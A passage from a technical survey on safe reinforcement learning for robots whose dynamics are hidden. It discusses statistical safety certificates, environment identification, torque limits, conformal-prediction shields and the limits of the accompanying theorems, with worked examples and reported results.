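The chance that at least one of 300 such statements is false could be as high as 3%, which exceeds the 1% error allowed for the whole certificate. But the chance that more than two are false is only about four in a million. The method therefore allows for a few unidentified environments with misleading lower bounds by counting them as failures. This raises ε somewhat but preserves the overall confidence. If the success probabilities were known exactly, 300 environments would give a risk bound of 1.5% at 99% confidence. With estimated probabilities, Schnitzer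 and colleagues report 2.7%.

They used 300 training and 300 verification environments in most benchmarks, with up to a million simulated runs in each. The table gives three results for their best policies.

| Task | Guaranteed success probability | True value in the worst sampled environment | Bound on share of environments below the guarantee | Measured share in 1,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
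| Drone in wind | 71.0% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 59.0% | 59.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with unreliable communication | 77.7% | 78.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The intervals lower the guaranteed performance by less than one percentage point, because a million runs make them very narrow. The remaining gap between 2.7% and the measured shares comes mostly from having only 300 environments, so more runs in those same environments could not close it.

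The guarantee is accurate, but the policies are far from safe by most standards. For the drone, the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 29% in 97.3% of winds and any failure probability in the other 2.7%.

The user can also raise the guaranteed level by discarding the hardest environments. Discarding five of the 300 verification environments raises the risk bound from 2.7% to 5.2%, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. For the drone, the measured shares below the new levels were 2.3% and 5.7%. Discarding environments changes the certificate but not the policy. The theorem requires the user to choose the number of discarded environments in advance. If the user computes all three levels and then picks one, the union bound guarantees only 97% confidence instead of 99%.

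The verification set plays no part in training, so the certificate is valid for a policy from any source. Schnitzer and colleagues also certified policies from a reinforcement learning method that trains on the worst sampled environment. The guaranteed success probability was 67.0% on the drone task, not far below the best policy's, and 0.02% on the vehicle task. The vehicle certificate was as valid as the others, and the policy did almost never succeed in its worst environment.

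### Testing before the algorithm returns a policy

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) builds the separate test into the learning algorithm. The user chooses a definition of safety, such as a minimum expected return in new environments, and a permitted error δ. The algorithm trains a candidate on some of the available environments and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate only if a statistical lower bound meets the requirement, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

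The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, which returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. An algorithm that never returned a policy would also satisfy this, so a useful evaluation must also report how often the algorithm returns one. Running the procedure repeatedly requires the same correction as the train-and-verify loop in the previous section.

### Reuse the environments or hold some back?

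The methods differ in what they certify as well as in how they use their data.

| Method | What the certificate bounds | Environments behind the bound | Use with neural policies | Example of bound against measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes control | Mean cost over new environments and policies drawn from P | All training environments | Yes, if the divergence stays small | 29.4% against 18.0% failed grasps |
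| Scenario approach with known dynamics | Share of environments with success probability below λ | All training environments | Tested on finite models only | 24.5% against 7.7% of winds |
| Scenario approach with learned dynamics | Share of environments with success probability below a chosen level | Separate verification set | Certificate allows any policy, but interval models need finite states | 2.7% against 0.3% of winds |
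| High-confidence generalisation | The user's chosen safety measure | Separate test set | Yes, since the test does not depend on the policy's form | Depends on the size of the test set |

A PAC-Bayes bound of 10% is not directly comparable to a scenario bound of 10%, because the first limits an average across environments and the second limits a share of environments.

For large state spaces, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest replacing the interval models with statistical tests that treat each environment as a black box. This would extend their method to most neural policies on tasks of limited length, but each environment would still need many runs.

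Basing the guarantee on the training environments saves only a modest amount of data. In the PAC-Bayes example with 1,000 environments, a divergence of 5 and no training failures, the bound was 1.4% at 99% confidence. A held-out test achieves the same bound with 335 failure-free runs, each in a different environment, which leaves 665 environments for training. Even with a divergence of zero, the 1,000 training environments would give a bound no tighter than 527 failure-free held-out runs.

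For the ground robot, training on 100 environments gave a collision rate of 8.7%, about the same as training on 10,000. With 1,000 environments available, engineers could have trained on 100 and tested on the other 900. At that rate they would expect about 78 collisions in testing, which gives a bound of about 11%, slightly better than the 12.1% that PAC-Bayes control obtained from all 1,000. Basing the guarantee on the training set makes more sense when the policy keeps improving with more environments, as it may for a network that must handle many kinds of room or object.

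## Can the robot identify its environment without taking unsafe risks?

A robot can adapt to its environment if its policy uses what it observes after it arrives. In the braking example, a robot without a friction sensor could regain some of its lost speed by estimating the friction coefficient μ from its own motion. The difficulty is at the start of a run, when the robot has to act safely before it has any observations.

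Safe actions may also reveal very little. If the robot never brakes harder than 0.2g, it stops in the same distance at μ = 0.2 and at μ = 0.8, so it cannot tell which floor it is on. To find out, it has to brake harder than the most slippery floor allows. This can be harmless for a wheeled robot, because braking hard from 1 m/s takes only 26 cm at μ = 0.2. A legged robot may have no safe way to test this if a single slip can make it fall.

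### Two silent readings

Suppose a floor is wet with probability 10%. The robot has a slip sensor that fires with probability 80% on a wet floor and 10% on a dry one, and the readings are independent given the floor. The robot drives slowly while it takes two readings, then speeds up only if both are silent. By Bayes' rule,

P(wet | two silent readings) = (0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.9²) = 0.004 / 0.733 ≈ 0.55%

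If the robot fails whenever it speeds up on a wet floor, it fails in 0.55% of the deployments where it speeds up, 0.4% of all deployments, and 4% of deployments on wet floors. It would therefore satisfy a 1% limit on the average failure probability but break a 1% limit that applies to every floor. The 4% doesn't depend on how common wet floors are. If only 1% of floors were wet, the overall rate would fall to 0.04%, but a customer with a wet floor would still face a 4% chance of failure.

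More readings can lower the risk on wet floors, and a rule that tolerates an occasional false alarm loses less reward on dry ones.

| Rule for speeding up | Failures on wet floors | Share of dry floors where the robot speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 readings silent | 4% | 81% |
| All of 3 readings silent | 0.8% | 73% |
| At most 1 of 5 readings fires | 0.7% | 92% |

Five readings give a better result than three in both columns, but the robot has to drive slowly for longer to collect them.

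### When the sensor model is wrong

These figures are correct only if the readings are independent. Suppose instead that the sensor never fires on a fifth of wet floors, because of a smooth film of water, and always fires on the rest. The probability that it fires on a single reading from a wet floor is still 80%, so engineers who check readings one at a time will find nothing wrong. But two silent readings now occur on 20% of wet floors instead of 4%, and the robot fails in 2% of all deployments.

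Extra readings make the error worse. After ten silent readings, the robot calculates a probability of about 3 in 100 million that the floor is wet. The true probability is 6%, up from 2.7% after two readings. It rises because a dry floor sometimes sets off a false alarm, while the film of water never triggers the sensor, so continued silence makes a wet floor more likely.

A missing floor type causes a similar problem. Suppose 1% of floors are oily, 10% are wet and 89% are dry. The sensor fires only 5% of the time on oil, and the robot fails if it speeds up there. If the robot's model includes only wet and dry floors, it treats no signal as evidence of a dry floor, so it speeds up on 90% of oily floors. Its overall failure rate rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only divides probability among the floor types in the model.

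### Identifying the configuration by experiment

In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) consider a robot with a small number of hidden configurations, such as different weights attached to it, and tune its controller while trying to avoid failures. Their method can conclude that no known configuration fits. For the first moments, they assume that engineers can supply one controller that is safe in every configuration with high probability. This controller may perform very badly; for a mobile robot on unknown surfaces, they suggest one that barely moves it.

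Each trial then works as follows:

1. The robot takes a measurement related to the configuration, such as a photograph of the weight. A classifier estimates the probability of each known configuration and bounds its own error for that particular photograph.
2. If the estimate minus the error bound exceeds a threshold, p_safe, for some configuration, the robot accepts that configuration.
3. Otherwise, it runs the safe controller with an added test signal and compares the recorded motion with stored recordings from each known configuration.
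4. If a stored recording matches, the robot accepts that configuration. If none does, it adds a new one to its list.
5. An existing algorithm called SafeOpt chooses a controller setting to try, using only settings that it predicts to be safe with high probability.

The robot adds the result of each identification experiment to the classifier's training data, so it should need fewer experiments over time.

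To compare two recordings, Baumann and Schön use the maximum mean discrepancy. If k measures how similar two recorded states are, X is the new recording and X_c a stored one, then

MMD² = mean k(X, X) + mean k(X_c, X_c) − 2 × mean k(X, X_c)

With unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only if the two recordings come from the same distribution, but no test on limited data is guaranteed to detect an arbitrarily small difference. Baumann and Schön therefore count two conditions as different configurations only if their discrepancy exceeds a minimum, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They argue that learning a new policy for a minor change would be inefficient, but a change below the minimum may still be harmful.

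They tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. Before each trial, they randomly chose to attach one of two weights or none, then photographed the pendulum with a smartphone. The robot identified the configuration correctly every time it ran an identification experiment, and the pole never dropped. But the formal guarantee did not cover every pair of configurations. To guarantee that the test could distinguish one of the weights from no weight, they would have needed about 350,000 samples, but they used 2,500.

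The safety theorem is also weaker than the measured results. It guarantees that a trial is safe with probability at least the product of p_safe and three confidence levels, so with p_safe = 0.8 the guarantee cannot exceed 80%. In a simulation with that threshold, the method had no failures in 1,000 iterations, while SafeOpt had 55 when it ignored the hidden configurations. The bound is loose partly because it treats every wrong identification as a failure.

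Running an identification experiment before every trial doubled the total experiment time. The classifier saved some of the added time, but less when configurations were hard to tell apart. In another simulation, the robot had to distinguish five weights from noisy height measurements. The classifier made no errors on weights whose heights were far apart, even with p_safe at 0.5. For the two closest heights, it rarely reached the threshold and was wrong more often when it did. The error bounds require a known limit on how sharply the probabilities can vary between measurements, and Baumann and Schön describe estimating this limit from data as an open problem.

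### Relaxing a torque limit as risk falls

A robot can also become less cautious without identifying its environment, if it measures how safely its current policy performs there. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) did this with the arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. They trained a policy in simulation, then continued training it on the target robot, starting with a low torque limit on every joint.

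They assume that damage can occur only on unsafe steps and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T. If u is the share of steps that are unsafe, expected damage is then at most u × T in suitable units. To keep it below a chosen limit D, they set

T = D / u′

where u′ is a cautious prediction of u after the next update. It adds two terms to the measured share of unsafe steps. One is the share of torques that the current limit cuts off, since a higher limit would let them through. The other is the share of the policy's action distribution that the update may change. Held and colleagues treat all of these new actions as unsafe. With their settings for training on the target robot, the policy update alone adds about 13 percentage points. If 5% of steps are unsafe and the limit cuts off 2% of torques, u′ is about 20%, and D = 0.5 gives a torque limit of about 2.5 N·m.

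In simulation, the arm's torque limit started at 0.1 N·m, which is below D, so the bound held even if every step was unsafe. The torque limit could rise by at most 5% per update, so reaching the maximum of 3 N·m took at least 70 updates, or about an hour of simulated motion. The full method kept the estimated damage below 0.5, but removing either of the two added terms led to violations. With other values of D, the estimated damage exceeded D in some trials, which Held and colleagues attribute to small batches of data.

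On the real robot, friction meant that the torque limit had to start at 1.8 N·m, with D = 1.3. The initial bound therefore held only if at most 72% of steps were unsafe, not for every policy. The estimated damage stayed below its limit in all three training runs. In a separate test, the robot swirled a full cup of almonds for 8.3 minutes at a time. Over five repetitions, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits.

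The method only suits tasks where weaker motion is safer. A humanoid with a low torque limit, for example, might be unable to catch itself when it stumbles. The method also uses the same torque limit in every state, and that limit depends on an average over recent steps, with no stated confidence in the average.

Later methods can decide at each step whether a cautious policy should take over. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, it takes over whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the limit. The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the robot may continue if the forecast is 5 but not if it is 7. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, which shrinks as the robot collects data, so the cautious policy intervenes less over time.

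The accompanying theorem states that, with high confidence, expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It assumes that the robot starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model of the dynamics, and that there are known bounds on how quickly the dynamics can change between nearby states.

### Learning across tasks before deployment

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses simulation to prepare both the cautious policy and its possible replacements. In meta-reinforcement learning, a robot trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one with less data. Each task is a constrained Markov decision process, so changing the configuration φ changes the task.

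Training has three steps:

1. Sample many tasks and keep a smaller representative set, so that almost any new task is close to one in the set. Two tasks are close if their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities all differ only slightly.
2. For each representative task, learn a nearly optimal policy and record its expected reward and cost.
3. Learn one cautious policy that meets the cost limit in every representative task with some margin to spare, ξ.

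In the test task, the robot selects the candidate policy with the highest recorded reward. Before each run, it chooses this candidate with probability α and otherwise uses the cautious policy. Because α starts at zero, the robot uses only the cautious policy at first. It compares its average reward and cost with the values predicted from training. If they differ by more than the error bounds allow, it discards the candidate, resets α to zero, and tries the next candidate. If they agree for enough runs, it raises α, eventually to nearly 1. The robot only has to determine whether the candidate performs as predicted, not which task it is in.

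The first increase in α has to be safe even if the candidate is as bad as possible. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the expected cost can exceed the limit by at most 10, and the cautious policy stays below the limit by 1. If we ignore small error terms, the first nonzero α is 1/21, or about 5%. The expected cost averaged over both policies then meets the limit whatever the candidate does, but the robot may use a very unsafe candidate in one run out of 21. Ni and Kamgarpour use "safe exploration" to mean a limit on the expected discounted cost of each mixture, not on the probability that a run contains a violation.

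The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With δ = 1% and 100,000 planned runs, as before, the robot must complete about 56,000 runs with the cautious policy before trying the candidate. At 20 seconds per run, this would take 13 days in an unchanged environment. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln M, where M is the number of tasks needed to represent the distribution. For M = 10 and δ = 1%, this is only 53%. Reaching 95% requires δ to be about 0.1%, and training would then start by sampling 48 million simulated tasks.

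Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a simulated 7 × 7 grid, where a hidden noise level determined how often the robot moved in a random direction. The best route was a short one between unsafe areas when noise was low, and a longer one around the edge when it was high. Across ten test tasks, their algorithm and three others all met the cost limit, and theirs lost roughly half as much reward during learning as the best of the others. However, the limit was loose enough that a policy with a 25% chance of entering an unsafe cell once, after five steps, would have met it.

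The cautious policy was easy to find in this grid because any policy that meets the limit at the highest noise level also meets it at lower ones. A drone in a crosswind of unknown direction has no single worst case, and there may be no policy that keeps the required margin in every wind direction.

### How much data any method needs

The amount of test data that the algorithm needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

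M / (ξ² Δ² (1 − γ)⁵)

where Δ is the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward and γ is the discount factor. Halving either the safety margin or the permitted shortfall at least quadruples the data. Doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), multiplies it by at least 32. M also grows as these requirements tighten, because each representative task then covers a smaller neighbourhood. It can grow very quickly with the number of hidden parameters. If ten values are enough to represent friction, five independent parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations.

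Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound: for some distributions of tasks, any algorithm needs at least this much data, up to logarithmic factors, to return a policy that is within Δ of the best reward and meets the cost limit. So no algorithm can avoid the dependence on M or ξ for every distribution.

The proof uses an artificial family of tasks that differ only in isolated transition probabilities, so data from one part of the environment gives no information about the others. If the hidden variable is friction, however, a few seconds of motion may rule out most of its possible values. Families with this kind of shared structure may need far less data.

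The lower bound also applies to algorithms that may sample any state and action and exceed the cost limit while learning. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm stays within the limit and needs about the same amount of data. So in the hardest families, requiring safety during learning increases the data needed by at most logarithmic factors, provided the robot starts with a cautious policy that has margin ξ.

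### Treating belief as part of the state

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, update the robot's belief at every step rather than comparing averages over thousands of runs, which can't help when the environment changes with every run. Ordinary reachability analysis works with the physical state x, such as position and speed. Li and colleagues add the belief b, which gives the probability of each possible task, and call the pair (x, b) an information state.

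Let V(x, b) be the highest achievable probability of never violating safety from that point on. If x is unsafe, V is zero. Otherwise,

V(x, b) = max over actions of E[V(next x, updated b)]

The expectation covers both the unknown task and the random outcome of the action. In the slip-sensor example, speeding up would be safe with probability 90% immediately, 97.6% after one silent reading, and 99.45% after two. A robot that requires 99% would wait for the second reading, even if its position and speed had not changed. The equation also accounts for the value of information, since an action that improves the robot's belief can lead to safer choices later.

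This theory is exact for a finite number of tasks, states and actions, if the robot knows the dynamics of each task and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues also define a discounted version that an iterative algorithm can solve more reliably. It equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average stopping time is about 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second.

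The theorems describe the safest policy, not the one that earns the most reward at a given level of safety. The safest policy in the slip-sensor example may drive slowly forever. To earn reward, a robot could take any action whose safety probability is above a threshold, but the risks would then add up over a run. The safety probability is also an average over the robot's belief, so it permits the 4% failure rate on wet floors.

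For robots with many joints, Li and colleagues' ISDAC algorithm replaces the exact calculation with neural networks. An encoder network summarises recent observations as a normal distribution over a few numbers that represent the task. One pair of networks learns to act safely and to predict the probability of staying safe, and another pair learns to earn reward. If the predicted safety of the reward-seeking action is below a threshold, the robot takes the safe network's action instead. Function encoders, which Kwon and colleagues use in their shield, are another way to represent hidden dynamics.

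Li and colleagues state no safety guarantee for ISDAC. Its networks can misjudge both the task and the probability of staying safe. ISDAC also samples one guess about the task from the encoder's distribution at each step, whereas the exact theory uses the whole belief. If a robot's belief put the probability of a wet floor at 10%, the guess could be "dry" nine times out of ten, and the safety network might then allow a speed that would be too risky under the full belief.

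ISDAC was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three training runs per method. In one benchmark, the robot had to run forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. ISDAC took almost no unsafe steps and earned competitive rewards. PEARL, a standard meta-reinforcement learning method without safety constraints, often broke the speed limits. A version of PEARL with an expected-cost constraint broke them less often, but its violations stayed well above zero.

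In both benchmarks, however, the hidden task changed only the reward, not the speed limit or the robot's dynamics, so the robot could stay safe without knowing which task it was in. The experiments show that ISDAC can adapt its goal while obeying a fixed limit, but they don't test whether it stays safe when friction or payload is hidden.

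## How can a shield block unsafe actions when the dynamics are hidden?

A robot that has estimated its hidden dynamics can predict where its next action will take it, but with some error. A shield that checks actions before the robot takes them therefore needs a margin for error that is large enough to block unsafe actions but small enough to allow useful ones. Conformal prediction sets this margin from errors in earlier predictions.

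### Turning past errors into a margin

Split conformal prediction uses one part of the data to train a predictor and another part, the calibration set, to measure its errors. Suppose a predictor of the robot's next position makes nine errors on the calibration set, in centimetres:

0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0

With n calibration errors and a target miss rate of η, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − η) rounded up. For nine errors and η = 20%, this is the eighth smallest, 1.8 cm. The guarantee assumes that the nine old errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so with probability 80% it is among the eight smallest of the ten, and therefore at most 1.8 cm.

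The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one gets a wide margin. But for η = 2%, the calibration set must contain at least 49 errors, and with exactly 49, the margin is the largest of them.

### 50,000 transitions from 50 floors

If the calibration errors come from many environments, the coverage is an average over those environments. A region with η = 2% could miss the true next state at every step on 2% of floors and never miss on the rest. The margin would then not protect a robot on any of the floors where the region misses, even though the average coverage is 98%.

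As with test runs, extra transitions from the same environments can't replace data from new ones. Suppose 5% of floors are icy, and the predictor's errors are always larger on ice than on other floors. Engineers record 1,000 transitions on each of 50 randomly drawn floors. There is a 28% chance that at most one of them is icy. In that case, the 98% margin is no larger than the smallest error recorded on ice, so nearly every new transition on ice falls outside it, and the overall miss rate is about 5% instead of 2%. With 50,000 transitions from 50,000 different floors, about 2,500 would come from ice, and the margin would be wide enough.

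Engineers can restore exchangeability by randomly choosing one transition from each floor. The 50 floors then give 50 errors, however long the robot drives on each, which is barely enough for η = 2%.

### Calibrating during the run

The robot could instead calibrate in the environment where it is working, so that icy and dry floors get different margins. But errors within a run are rarely exchangeable. A robot that starts slowly and then speeds up will usually make larger errors later.

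Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin as errors arrive. It replaces η with a working value η_t and updates it after every step:

η_(t+1) = η_t + ρ(η − m_t)

Here m_t is 1 if the region missed the true next state and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a small step size. A miss lowers η_t, which widens the next region, while a hit raises η_t slightly and narrows it.

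Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses is at most ηT + η₁/ρ + 1, where η₁ is the starting value. With η = η₁ = 2% and ρ = 0.005, a robot would have at most 23 misses in 900 steps, compared with a target of 18. The bound holds for any sequence of errors, so it doesn't assume exchangeability or a distribution over environments. However, the proof requires the region to include every possible state whenever η_t falls to zero or below.

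The bound limits how many misses occur, but not when. All 23 could fall in the half-second when the robot turns next to a person.

### How the adaptive shield chooses an action

The shield by Kwon and colleagues combines this calibration with a quick estimate of the hidden dynamics. The estimate comes from a function encoder, a small set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k called basis functions. Before deployment, these networks train on 1,000 simulated episodes with different values of φ, so that a weighted sum of them can approximate the dynamics in any of the training environments:

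predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The networks then stay fixed, and only the coefficients b₁, …, b_k depend on the environment. The robot computes them from recent transitions by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors.

A case with one basis function shows the idea. Suppose a robot's acceleration is b times its motor force. It accelerates at 0.52 m/s² with a force of 10 N and at 0.98 m/s² with 20 N. Least squares gives

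b = (10 × 0.52 + 20 × 0.98) / (10² + 20²) = 0.0496

so the robot behaves as if its mass were 1/b, or about 20 kg. With several basis functions, the calculation requires solving a small system of linear equations, which is much faster than retraining a network. But the coefficients can only reflect what the robot has done recently. If it has only driven straight ahead, the data may say little about how it turns, and small measurement errors can then change the coefficients a lot.

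The policy receives the coefficients as an input in place of φ. When a preliminary check finds a hazard nearby, the shield also takes these steps:

1. Sample N candidate actions from the policy.
2. Predict the next state for each one, including the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. Use adaptive conformal prediction to calculate a radius Γ that should contain the prediction error with probability 1 − η.
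4. Keep the candidates whose predicted distance is greater than d + 2Γ, where d is the required distance.
5. Choose at random among the k highest-scoring candidates that passed.
6. If no candidate passed, take the one with the highest score anyway.

The margin is 2Γ because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may each be wrong by up to Γ. If the robot must stay 20 cm away and Γ is 3 cm, a candidate action needs a predicted distance above 26 cm. Of three candidates at 31, 28 and 24 cm, the first two would pass. If Γ rose to 6 cm, the threshold would be 32 cm and all three would fail. The robot would then take the action at 31 cm, which might still be safe but falls short of the conformal margin.

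The robot does not apply the conformal region during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects its first calibration errors, so its protection is weakest when it knows least about its environment.

### Training the policy to need fewer corrections

Kwon and colleagues also change the training objective so that the policy proposes fewer dangerous actions. Let V be the policy's expected future cost in the current state. The regulariser for an action a is

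−(part of V that comes from actions close to a) / (V + a small constant)

The regulariser's value for an action always lies between −1 and 0. If actions close to full speed account for 70% of the expected future cost, full speed gets a value of about −0.7. Training multiplies this value by a weight α and adds the result to the expected reward. The regulariser also penalises actions merely for being common, because an action the policy often chooses accounts for more of the expected cost. According to Kwon and colleagues, this encourages the policy to try actions it has explored less.

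The consistency result concerns policies that never violate safety. Their expected cost is zero, so the regulariser is zero for all of them. Among these policies, the one with the highest regularised objective therefore also has the highest reward.

The result does not show that training will choose a policy from this group. The regulariser can reduce a policy's overall objective by at most α, so an unsafe policy still scores higher if it earns more than α in extra expected reward. In the experiments, α was at most 1, while successful policies on several tasks earned total rewards of 10 to 30. Training therefore still relies partly on the underlying algorithm's cost constraint to steer it away from unsafe policies.

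### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem applies to one hidden configuration φ and bounds the long-run share of steps that violate safety:

long-run cost rate ≤ η + ε̄(1 − η)

Let ε_t be the probability that no action passes the check at step t. Then ε̄ is the long-run average of ε_t, or the upper limit of that average if it never settles. If some action passes at step t, the probability of a violation is at most η. If none passes, the proof uses the worst case, a probability of 1. The overall probability of a violation at step t is therefore at most η(1 − ε_t) + ε_t, which rearranges to the expression in the theorem.

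With η = 2%, the bound is 2% if a passing action always exists, 6.9% if none exists at 5% of steps, and 100% if none ever exists. Nobody knows ε̄ before deployment, and it depends on the policy and φ. Even at a 2% rate, every run could still contain a violation.

The theorem states as well that the shielded policy maximises expected reward. The proof addresses only the cost.

### Does the argument hold?

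The proof assumes that the region misses with probability at most η at each step. Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, because it controls only the number of misses over time, but that is enough for a slightly weaker bound. A violation can happen at a checked step only if the region missed or no action passed, so the long-run violation rate is at most η + ε̄. With η = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, this is 7% instead of 6.9%. Steps at which the region includes every possible state count towards ε̄, since no action can pass then.

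Both versions describe an endless run, in which the 100 warm-up steps make no difference. But they make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode. If the robot violated safety at 20% of the warm-up steps, those violations alone would produce a cost rate of 2% for the episode.

Choosing the candidate with the largest predicted distance from the obstacle is also risky because it favors candidates whose distance was overestimated. Suppose ten candidates are equally far from the obstacle, and the predictor has an independent 2% chance of overestimating each distance by more than the margin. The chosen candidate is the one with the largest overestimate, which exceeds the margin with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The effect is smaller if similar actions have similar errors or if some candidates are much safer than others. Choosing at random among the top k candidates also reduces it.

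A margin calibrated once, on actions from an unshielded policy, would not account for this selection. The adaptive version accounts for it over time because it measures errors on the actions the robot takes. If selection causes more misses, the region widens until the miss rate returns to about 2%. But a wider region rejects more candidates, so some of the problem moves from η to ε̄.

The theorem assumes that the shield finds a passing action whenever one exists, which holds only as the number of sampled candidates, N, goes to infinity. If each sampled action has a 10% chance of passing, the shield finds no passing action 35% of the time with 10 samples and 0.5% of the time with 50. For a real shield, ε̄ should therefore count every step at which no *sampled* action passes.

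Finally, the check covers only the next state. In the braking example, a robot travelling at 3 m/s moves 6 cm per step at 50 steps a second, but needs 2.3 m to stop on the most slippery floor. When an obstacle is 1 m away, every action leads to a safe next state, yet a collision may already be unavoidable. The shield would accept actions until the last few centimetres and then find none that pass. The robot would then hit the obstacle, although the theorem would still hold because those last steps raise ε̄.

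### Results in simulation

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield with two simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, Point and Car. Each had four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. In training, each hidden parameter ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times its normal value. For testing, the researchers drew each parameter with equal probability from 0.15–0.3 or 1.7–2.5 times its normal value, and added two hazards to every task except the circle. On the circle task, they drew damping only from the upper range because low values made the simulator unstable. They set η to 2% and trained each method with three random seeds.

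The six established comparison algorithms received the true parameters, but they still did worse with the Point robot when those parameters varied between episodes than when they stayed fixed. Their total return during training fell from 25.9 to 16.5, and their total cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

Kwon and colleagues report that combining the regulariser and the shield gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than the comparison algorithms, in both the training and test environments. Another comparison examines the two parts separately, using PPO-Lag, a standard primal-dual algorithm. Each entry gives the total reward per episode and the share of steps with a safety violation near the end of training. The regulariser's weight is 1, and the shield has 20 candidates.

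| Task | PPO-Lag with true parameters | With regulariser | With regulariser and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 18.2 / 3.35% | 17.0 / 2.79% | 17.1 / 2.75% |
| Point, button | 10.8 / 2.94% | 9.7 / 2.44% | 8.8 / 2.67% |
| Point, push | 0.2 / 1.15% | 0.4 / 0.59% | 0.2 / 0.82% |
| Point, circle | 30.9 / 13.38% | 26.1 / 2.15% | 28.8 / 2.03% |
| Car, goal | 15.9 / 3.36% | 16.4 / 3.60% | 16.0 / 3.43% |
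| Car, button | 8.6 / 3.58% | 8.1 / 3.78% | 7.6 / 2.64% |
| Car, push | 0.0 / 1.14% | 0.0 / 0.99% | 0.1 / 1.22% |
| Car, circle | 11.5 / 2.57% | 11.4 / 1.74% | 10.3 / 0.93% |

The full method had a lower cost rate than PPO-Lag on six of the eight tasks. The largest reduction, on Point's circle task, came almost entirely from the regulariser. Adding the shield to the regulariser lowered the cost rate further on five tasks with 20 candidates, but on only two with 10. With three seeds, many of these differences are within the variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent pattern as the number of candidates changed, and attribute this partly to large prediction errors, which can make the safety scores unreliable.

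On five tasks, the cost rate with the shield was above 2%. This does not contradict the theorem, because ε̄ can be greater than zero. For Car's goal task, the bound allows the measured 3.43% if at least 1.5% of steps had no action that passed. Setting η = 2% therefore does not guarantee that at most 2% of steps will be unsafe. Over 1,000 steps, a rate of 3.43% means about 34 unsafe steps, more than the customary limit of 25.

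The shield was active at about 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task. This rate is not an estimate of ε̄, since the shield usually activates because a hazard is near, and some candidate actions may still pass. The computation added at most about 0.3 seconds to an episode. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.3 milliseconds per step, compared with the 20 milliseconds available at 50 steps a second.

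In environments outside the training range, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as two other models that received the true parameters. It also led to higher rewards and fewer violations than a transformer that inferred the dynamics from the same number of transitions. In a test with HalfCheetah, 14 parameters varied, including friction, limb lengths and gear ratios. Five basis functions were enough for the shielded policy to achieve a better trade-off than an algorithm with the true parameters. All of these tests took place in simulation, which lacks most of the sensor noise and delay that would add to the prediction error on a real robot.

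### Checking actions against a cost budget

A shield that checks only the next state misses danger that builds up later. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares an action's predicted future cost with the run's remaining cost budget. The method adds a shield to a policy that adapts without further training by keeping a record of earlier runs in the same environment. An encoder summarizes the environment from this record, and four networks use the summary to predict the future cost of each candidate action. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions.

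When an action's predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x), where x is the predicted excess, rather than forbidding the action. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, leaving 6. An action with a predicted future cost of 5 keeps its full weight, and one with a predicted cost of 7 gets a weight of 0.37. If these are the only two sampled candidates, the robot takes the second one 27% of the time. If both had a predicted cost of 9, their weights would be equal and the shield would not affect the choice. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues chose this soft rule because a hard threshold is sensitive to prediction errors, and they found that the two rules gave similar results in most environments.

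The accompanying theorem follows the safety margin, which is the remaining budget minus the lowest predicted future cost among the candidates. From one step to the next, this margin is at least

(remaining budget − predicted cost of the chosen action) − cost prediction error − effect of state prediction error

The cost prediction error here is how much the networks underestimate the immediate cost plus the predicted cost afterwards. The sum of these errors, plus a term for each time the robot chose something other than the lowest-cost candidate, bounds how far a run can exceed its budget. According to the paper, the theorem does not certify the safety of the running system.

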